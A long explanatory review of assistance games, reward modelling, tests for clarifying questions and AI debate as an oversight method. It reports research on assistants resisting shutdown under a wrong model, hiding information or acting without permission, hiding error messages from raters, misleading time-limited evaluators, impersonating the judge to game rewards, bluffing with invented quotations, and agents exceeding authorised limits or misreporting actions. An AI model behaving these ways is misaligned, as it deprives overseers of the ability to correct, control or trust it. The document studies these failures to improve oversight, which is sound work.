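AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good solution. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game with many rounds. In each round the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure performance against the best fixed pair of rules, one for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action.

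They call the shortfall assistance regret. If $r_t(\pi_{\mathbf{H}}, \pi_{\mathbf{R}})$ is the reward that a pair of rules would earn in round $t$, and $T$ is the number of rounds, then

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_{\mathbf{H}}, \pi_{\mathbf{R}}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_{\mathbf{H}}, \pi_{\mathbf{R}}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(\pi^{(t)}_{\mathbf{H}}, \pi^{(t)}_{\mathbf{R}}\big)$$

where $\pi^{(t)}$ marks the rules that the players actually used in round $t$. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least $\alpha$ times the best possible.

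Their algorithms achieve this for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds, that is about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.001 per round over the same million rounds.

The assistant's rule gives one response to each action the human can take, and the human picks the action whose response best suits their preference. If there are three preferences but only two actions, the rule may have to serve one preference badly. Each added response also helps less when the rule already has good ones. For problems like this, efficient algorithms can guarantee 63% of the best solution's value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share here unless RP = NP, a claim about fast randomised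 algorithms that most computer scientists think is false.

The players also have to coordinate while learning separately. The human's algorithm plans both rules but rarely changes its plan. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and adjusts quickly when the plan changes. The extra regret from learning separately depends on how often the plan changes and how fast the assistant adjusts.

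This is a weak guide to chatbots. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, as if each user gave an honest rating. Each preference lasts for only one action and one response, so the assistant can't ask a clarifying question and get a reply. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list longer interactions under a fixed preference as a possible extension.

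The limit doesn't apply to an assistant that treats users' behaviour as fixed. In this one-round game, it can choose the response with the highest average reward for each human action. The difficulty comes from choosing both players' rules together, which reward modelling doesn't involve.

### When the model of the user is wrong

One attraction of assistance games is that they give an uncertain assistant a reason to accept correction. Suppose a planned action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the user, who knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting the user decide is worth 2 on average, because the user stops the bad action and allows the good one.

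*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this reasoning fails if the assistant has the wrong model of what people value. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the assistant calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$. It then prefers the risky action whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

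In 5% of cases the system has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the risky action loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the system treats it as evidence about $\theta$ and has already calculated that the action is good for any $\theta$.

If designers program the system to obey shutdown instructions regardless of its calculations, the human can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and shutting the system down if it disobeys. But if the faulty system can avoid the state in which the button works, the losses return. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to its expected loss from shutting down works only if it loses something by avoiding the button.

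The wrong distribution over goals can cause the same failure even without a programming error. Suppose an assistant's model includes only two meanings of "When were computers invented?", and the user wants a third, the date of the first home computer. If the user rejects both answers, the assistant can only treat the rejection as a mistake or as weak evidence for one of the two meanings in its model. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that CIRL systems may also ignore instructions from people who don't act rationally.

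### When each side sees only part of the situation

The standard game assumes that the human can see everything except the assistant's thoughts. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goals might hide information.

An assistant may hide information to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. It no longer has this reason to hide them if it can explain the problem without penalty and the user understands.

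The assistant may also hide information to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user always picks the machine they like best, and the assistant needs to know whether they prefer one built around graphics processors. It could disguise one of two ordinary machines as a graphics machine and watch which they choose. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if the two can communicate freely, as they can when clarifying questions take little effort.

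The third reason is human error. A user must choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when options are closer in value. Under their formula, the user earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should offer the summary.

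This doesn't necessarily deceive the user. A user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the shortened list which versions work. But real users rarely know the policy, and they may assume the list is complete.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to shutdown. An assistant has written code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system they have, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four cases are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

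| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which earns 1 on average. The assistant does better to run old-version code without asking and ask only about new-version code, which earns 1.75. This holds even though the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

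Giving the user more information can even make the best assistant ask for permission less often. But an assistant that can tell the user everything it has seen can always defer without losing anything, and it never needs to defer if the user can tell it everything. Clarifying questions and requests for permission therefore serve different purposes, and a protocol's designers may want both. With both, the assistant would ask which system the user has and still wait for approval before deleting anything.

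Garber and colleagues add that the shared payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always the one they would want.

### Which of these costs reward modelling shares

Reward modelling doesn't remove these incentives to hide information or act without permission. A policy trained with an accurate model of users' scores for whole conversations maximises the same average as an assistant that plans against the same users, so it has the same incentives to shorten the list or run the code without asking. Unlike the planning assistant, it can also raise its score by hiding a failure, because users score what they can see.

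Reward modelling can also require a model of the user, because developers who train a policy with simulated users depend on the simulator even if they don't plan with it. They can instead collect conversations and scores from real users, so they don't have to specify a distribution of goals, but these data can still miss people whose goals or habits are unusual.

Reward modelling avoids the computation of planning during training, but the policy has to find good behaviour by trial and error, which is where PPO failed in Minecraft. Conversation poses a similar problem, because a policy that can't yet use the answers to its questions will learn not to ask. This may matter less for language models, since they start with far more knowledge of what people want than the Minecraft assistants did, and PIR learned to ask by trial and error after training on examples.

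Reward modelling has an advantage in teaching an assistant to stop when told. In an assistance game, the assistant obeys a stop instruction because of its beliefs about the user, so it may disobey when those beliefs are wrong. With reward modelling, developers can score obedience directly as a rule of the protocol, much as DeepMind scored Sparrow's rules. This resembles Carey's programmed shutdown, but training makes obedience more likely without guaranteeing it.

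## Testing whether the protocol has been learned

Training against a score makes a behaviour more likely, but it doesn't show how reliable the behaviour is or where it fails. An evaluation should measure how often the trained system asks questions when it should and when it shouldn't, and whether it uses the answers. It should also test whether the system follows the protocol in long conversations, on new topics, under pressure and when the rules change.

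### Deciding which requests need a question

A tester first has to label each request as needing a clarifying question or not. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* concludes that ambiguous wording is a poor guide, since speakers often leave things vague on purpose to save time.

A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives a more useful rule: the system should ask if at least two plausible readings of a question lead to different answers that it can reliably give. The label then depends on what the system knows. An assistant that knows the dates of both the first working computer and the theoretical concept should ask which one the user means, while an assistant that knows neither date should say so.

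A question is also needless if the assistant could have found the answer itself. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone assistants that can read the user's history, and separates details that the history reveals from details that only the user knows. Adding a clarification step made the assistants ask more of the necessary questions and finish more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were needless.

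Some protocols also require the assistant to report a problem or get permission. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks that test these behaviours as well as asking for missing information. An agent returning a shirt for a larger size might have to ask which shirt, report that the size is out of stock, or get approval for a higher price. A simulated user has a list of the facts the agent lacks and deflects other questions with replies such as "Please decide it yourself". A program checks whether the agent asked for every fact on the list. This check catches missed questions, but an agent that asked about everything would also pass.

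### Counting hits, misses and needless questions

Suppose a tester has 200 requests, half of which need a question, and tries three assistants on them. One never asks, one always asks, and one asks a question on 70% of the requests that need one and 10% of those that don't.

| Assistant | Hits (asked when needed) | Misses (answered when a question was needed) | Needless questions | Clear requests answered directly | Accuracy |
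|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Selective | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 80% |

Accuracy here is the share of requests on which the assistant chose correctly between asking and answering. An assistant that never asks and one that always asks get the same accuracy, although users would have very different experiences with them.

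The problem gets worse when clear requests are more common. The next table keeps the 100 requests that need a question and raises the number of clear ones to 900. It also shows how much value users lose if, as in the earlier computer example, a missed question loses them 0.2 on average and a needless one 0.1.

| Assistant | Hits | Misses | Needless questions | Accuracy | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
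| Never asks | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 20 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Selective | 70 | 30 | 90 | 88% | 15 |

The assistant that never asks now has the highest accuracy, although the selective one serves users better. The selective assistant's two rates are 70% and 10% in both tables, so a tester should report both rates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' 2022 model had equivalent rates of about 55% and 1%.

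The same effect appears in real models. Su and Healey found that fine-tuning raised their models' accuracy at choosing between asking and answering by a little over 10 points. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked, but they still did well on accuracy because most turns were clear. Su and Healey also report macro F1, which averages a model's scores on each type of turn, so that rare types count as much as common ones. It rose by 0.42 for one model and 0.40 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second table, the assistant that never asks would have a macro F1 of 0.47 and the selective one 0.73.

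Question rates also depend on the context a model receives and the software that runs it. Su and Cardie found that models asked even less often when they received Wikipedia passages along with the question. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. Part of each task's instructions was removed or made vague. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A tester should therefore measure the whole system that people will use.

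### Checking that the reply changes the answer

A system can learn to ask sensible clarifying questions without learning to use the replies. Accuracy alone may not reveal this. An assistant that asks which date the user wants, then gives the machine's date regardless of the reply, will still be right for the 70% of users who wanted that date.

A better test changes only the reply. The tester saves the conversation up to the assistant's question, then continues it once with "the first working machine" and once with "the theoretical idea". An assistant that uses the reply gives a different date for each reply. The score is the share of such pairs in which both answers fit their replies, and the assistant in the example would get zero.

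An agent may also ask a useless question. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes agents that notice a problem but ask something like "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details. Others invent a constraint, for example by announcing that they will assume the data is sorted. *One More Turn, Less Regret* warns against asking the user for the final answer.

In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), 60% to 70% of clarifying questions, depending on the model, got no usable information from a simulated user. Questions about the user's region were a common example. They sounded natural, but the simulated user's hidden request didn't specify a region. The high rate is partly due to the simulator, which replies "unknown" to anything outside that request, whereas a real user might have had a region in mind.

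To measure how much a system loses by having to interact, a tester can give it the missing facts at the start and compare the results. On *AppWorld-UL*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of tasks when it had to get the facts from the user and 78.1% when it already had them. The need to interact therefore accounted for about 36 points of failure, and the other 22 points were unrelated to missing facts.

Systems are more likely to learn the form of the protocol without its substance if the reward scores their questions but not the outcome. SpeakRL used this kind of reward, although its policy did complete more bookings after training.

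### Long conversations, new topics and pressure

A small error rate per turn adds up over a long conversation. If its errors are independent, a system that follows a rule on 95% of turns will complete a 20-turn conversation without a violation only 36% of the time. Testers should therefore report how often a system completes a whole conversation without breaking the rule.

Long conversations are difficult for assistants, and so are changes that users propose and then withdraw. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a test that separates the two effects. In one conversation, a user states a requirement, then repeatedly proposes a replacement and rejects it. In a matched conversation, the user instead sends the same number of neutral messages about the requirement. The original requirement applies throughout both. If the assistant follows it only in the neutral conversation,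 the rejected proposals caused the failure.

Testers should also repeat each test, because a single success may be luck. Huang and colleagues ran every task three times. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once on 39.9% of tasks with incomplete instructions, but all three times on only 11.0%.

To test the policy on new topics, developers need to hold back whole subjects from training. If they hold back only individual questions, the policy may do well by recognising familiar kinds of ambiguity. A policy trained on trivia, where the missing detail is often a date or a name, might not notice that a medical question leaves out the patient's age.

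Pressure tests give the system a reason to break the protocol. For example, the user might insist on an immediate answer, or the task might be easier to finish without permission. The right response depends on the protocol's purpose. If it exists to serve the user's wishes, the assistant should guess when the user says "just guess", because the user now minds questions more. If the protocol requires confirmation before every payment, the assistant should still ask for it.

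The hardest test uses protocols that the system never saw in training. A developer who has trained a policy to ask about ambiguous requests could tell it to list every possible meaning with its answer and ask nothing, or to ask exactly two questions before giving advice. If the policy still asks one question each time, it has learned a habit rather than how to follow a protocol. The right comparison is the model before training, given the same instructions, since it may already follow written rules fairly well. The training results in earlier sections don't include this test, so they don't show that reward modelling teaches systems to follow protocols in general.

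### Overoptimisation over repeated rounds

If the reward model has learned that conversations with a question usually end well, the policy may ask more and more questions, and its score will keep rising after users have become irritated. Developers can detect this by having people who didn't supply the training data score conversations from several points in training, and comparing those scores with the reward model's.

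The usual remedy is to refresh the reward model's data as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of human raters. A reward model about a hundred times smaller learned from those choices, and the policy then trained against the smaller model. Because the large model could score every output, the researchers could compare the learned score with the "true" one throughout.

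After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. In later rounds it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the two scores narrowed. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on data from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest data. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round also helped a lot. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, its true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A developer who discovers overoptimisation late would therefore do better to go back to an earlier model than to try to fix the problem with more training.

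Average scores can also hide the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models and found that they diverged again when the policy moved far from its starting point, even in later rounds. Testers should therefore read the highest-scoring conversations individually, because training pushes the policy towards them.

The experiment used small models and single replies, and its simulated raters never got tired or fell for a bad argument. With human raters, new rounds of judgement can't correct mistakes that the raters keep making.

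### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when raters don't see everything the system did. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of an episode $\tau$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)$ be the value that a rater expects after seeing only part of it. The rater's errors are

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

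where $E^+$ measures overestimation and $E^-$ underestimation. With unlimited comparisons, standard training finds the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy isn't truly the best, Lang and colleagues prove that it must have at least one of two faults. It may raise its apparent value by increasing overestimation, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may reduce underestimation at the expense of true value, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, and that raters make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

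Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The numbers here are made up for illustration. The installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 6, a failure −6 and skipping the installation 0. The assistant can also hide error messages, which lowers the value of either outcome by 1. The true average value of installing the software is therefore 1.2 if the assistant does it openly and 0.2 if it hides errors.

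The rater sees only the log. When an installation succeeds, the success appears in the log and the rater gives it 6. When a failure is hidden, the log contains nothing about the installation. The rater then thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the step, and gives a rating of −1.4. The average rating is therefore 3.0 for hiding errors and 1.2 for being open about them, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. Hiding errors loses its advantage only if the rater thinks there is at least an 86% chance that a missing entry means a hidden failure.

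An assistant may overjustify its work. If raters suspect that it has skipped a step, it may fill the log with detail they would rather not read. In a protocol that allows clarifying questions, it might ask needless ones to look careful.

Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm exact information about what the rater could see and would believe. This led to the best policy in three of four small test cases where standard training had failed. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to rule that out. Developers rarely know what raters believe, so it is more practical to show raters more. A tester can have one group score the transcript alone and another score it with the full action log. If the first group's scores are consistently higher, the transcript makes the system look better than it is.

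Raters can also have all the evidence but too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a language model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. After training with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, the language model was barely more accurate, but evaluators approved its answers more often. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance.

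The result was similar with a reward model trained on public chatbot preferences and with a programming model. Evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance here, though it had almost perfectly identified a model with a deliberately planted flaw. The models were small by current standards, and three minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage. But people who supervise very capable systems will often be short of time too.

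More recent work suggests that clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that an installer could fit within a week. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

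People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They also felt better understood and more satisfied. They were more likely to miss a broken requirement when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. The questions also made the recommendations fit people's preferences better, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit.

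If being asked a question makes users overlook errors, a reward model trained on their ratings of finished conversations will overrate conversations that contain questions, and the policy will learn to ask too many. Developers can check for this effect by planting known errors after some clarifying questions and measuring how many of the errors users notice. Debate has the same problem when judges don't check a critic's claims.

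### Whether frontier systems keep to agreed limits

Recent models usually respect limits that the instructions state in full. Huang and colleagues gave agents 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and varied how clearly the instructions stated what they were allowed to do.

| Instructions about limits | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
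| Stated in full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that agents finished the job without checking what they were allowed to do. It doesn't show disobedience, because nobody had told them the rule. The estimated effect of clarification implies that agents asked for it in at most about 10% of these runs. The ambiguous instructions are a fairer test, because agents could see that some limit applied, and they still overstepped more than half the time.

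*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, three agents that write and run code. The tests involved operating software systems, where a wrong command can do serious damage. When instructions left the target unclear, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that an action could have wide effects did little to change their behaviour.

The best-known case from a developer's own testing is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which summarises findings first reported by the Wall Street Journal, states that in some tests the model exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and that it didn't always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't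 quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations. It gives no failure rates, so it can't show how often the model overstepped, but it does show that a leading developer thought the problem serious enough to hold back a product.

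The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. These changes may be related, since a system that has learned to keep going has more chances to pass the point where it should have asked. A reward for finishing tasks would encourage continuing without asking unless the score also penalised unauthorised steps.

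An evaluator who saw only the model's own account of its work could have missed some of those steps. Tests of whether a system stays within its limits therefore need a record of its actions that the system didn't write.

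## Using the trained behaviour in debate

In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to point out what the first omits. Researchers have both prompted and trained language models to debate, so debate provides some of the best evidence on whether a system can learn its part in an oversight protocol from a score.

### Roles, turns and rewards

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a safety method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The debaters are usually copies of the same model. In some debates, one side always speaks second. Earlier work found that this order can bias the judge towards the second speaker, so Carro, Mester and colleagues had both sides speak at once in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

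In a common variant, a proposer gives an answer, a critic responds to it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct.

If the judge ends up giving debater A's answer a probability $p$ of being right, the two rewards are

$$R_A = p, \qquad R_B = 1 - p$$

If $p$ is 0.75, A receives a reward of 0.75 and B receives 0.25. The total never changes, so each debater gains only what the other loses. Researchers call this a zero-sum game, although the rewards sum to one.

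Nobody needs to know the right answer to compute these rewards. The method relies on the hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises a theorem that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Trained models don't play perfectly, so the theorem doesn't establish how well debate works in practice.

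Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent. They typically assign the system the right answer half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, since the judge hears only one side.

### What carries over from assistance

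A policy that has learned to hold a clarifying exchange has some of the skills a debater needs. It keeps to its turn, responds to what the other party wrote, and looks for the point that decides the outcome.

Debaters and assistants have different incentives, though. Suppose the judge has misread the question in a way that favours debater A, and gives A's answer a probability of 0.6. If A corrected the mistake, the probability would fall to 0.4. An assistant that shared the judge's reward would correct it, but a debater would lose 0.2 by doing so, and the protocol relies on B to point out the mistake.

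Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a critic's reward overrode its cooperative instructions. They trained a model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. The critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was one minus the solver's. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, and sometimes objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problem instead. Another critic, prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution, ended up behaving the same way. An assistant's habit of helping the judge would probably fade under this reward too.

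Developers could reward the critic for helping the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed solver, rewarding the critic when the judge reached the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although another critic, rewarded for classifying the solutions itself, learned to do so reasonably well. The judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade. Rewarding correct verdicts also requires known answers. The zero-sum reward doesn't, but it gives the critic a reason to mislead the judge.

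Asking good questions, the most distinctive skill of a clarifying assistant, may matter less in debate. Some versions let the judge question the speakers, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found in preliminary tests that this had no significant effect on accuracy. None of the experiments below started from a policy trained in assistance, so they can't show whether such training gives a debater a head start.

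### Models that didn't answer each other

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports that in Anthropic's earlier attempts at debate, models failed to engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough for several rounds of argument. The 2023 experiment therefore used only opening statements. Neither debater saw the other's argument, and each tried to answer the objections it expected.

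The debaters, based on Claude 2, argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge's instructions told it to trust only verified ones. The reward came from $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the judge's raw scores for naming A or B as the winner:

$$R_A = \ell_A - \ell_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad R_B = -R_A$$

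With $p$ at 0.75, the rewards are 1.10 and −1.10. The calculation inverts the Bradley-Terry formula, since the judge's preference determines the difference between the scores. The experiment at first added each argument's score from an ordinary preference model, but this proved unnecessary.

Training made the debaters more convincing. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to predict the right answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, which matters because oversight has to keep working as the debaters improve.

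Newer models can sustain a debate with much less help. Carro and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides, with three speeches per side, without training it to debate. Because developers train such models to be truthful, a debater assigned a false claim might drift towards its opponent's position and restate it. The researchers therefore required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning.

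### Training debaters on a learned judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) came closest to standard reward modelling, because its judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements of earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

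The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, trained first to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then with rewards from the judge. At each turn, the debater under training wrote two speeches for the same side, and the program simulated the rest of the debate after each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in that side. The same look-ahead method helped with clarifying questions.

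Ordinary direct preference optimisation records only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also kept the size of the difference, by training towards the preference probability

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. If two speeches earn 0.60 and 0.50, the target is a 67% preference for the better one. If they earn 0.90 and 0.50, it is 94%. A plain comparison would treat these cases alike, and that loss of information is what distorted the comparisons between guesses and clarifying questions.

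The fully trained model beat the imitation-only model in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training rewarded only persuasion. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

They compared four ways of presenting the arguments, averaging over models from different points in training:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
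|---|---|
| One side's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Both sides' cases together, written independently | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from the judge reading both sides, and little from the debaters' replies to each other. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-round debates. Either the debaters didn't refute each other well, or the judge made little use of their refutations.

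Having an opponent did affect what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted about 70% fewer and repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which hadn't judged during training. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge, a form of overoptimisation.

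A gain of 4 points is modest, and it comes from a setting that suits debate. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, so much of the debaters' job was finding good quotations. An AI system that reasons better than its judge poses a harder problem, because the judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the argument.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues studied that harder problem with maths questions that the judge could read in full. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that followed a prompt and stayed fixed, so the experiment tested training on verdicts without a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The solver wrote a solution, the critic replied, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that its answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the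 remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge's weights hadn't changed.

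With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its peak accuracy of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. Keeping the peak accuracy matters more than the small gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. Slower learning may explain some of the persistence, since the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic, but it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

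They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in standard preference collection. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster than it did a judge that saw only one. A comparison gives the judge two solutions, but neither includes criticism of the other.

The debates themselves were less impressive. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

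They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. A program could catch invented quotations, as one did for story quotations in the 2023 protocol, but a judge would still need to check other false claims.

Letting the solver reply to the critic made this weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the researchers saw no benefit from the extra turn. Rebuttals can therefore be useful in training when the judge is weak, even though the solver used them partly to write in capital letters and make accusations.

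The solver's answers improved even when the critic behaved badly. This helps developers who want to deploy the solver alone, but it is less encouraging for recursive oversight, which needs a critic whose claims a person can rely on.

### Whether debate helps a judge without training

Other experiments skip training and test whether a judge decides better after reading a debate between existing models. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text under discussion, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. An earlier 2024 study that Kenton also led found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

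Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate succeed or fail in this second setting. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer a rule from example grids. The proposer wrote an answer and the critic decided whether to agree with it, so neither had to defend a claim it thought false. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

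They scored the judge by macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the answer on its own.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
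| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

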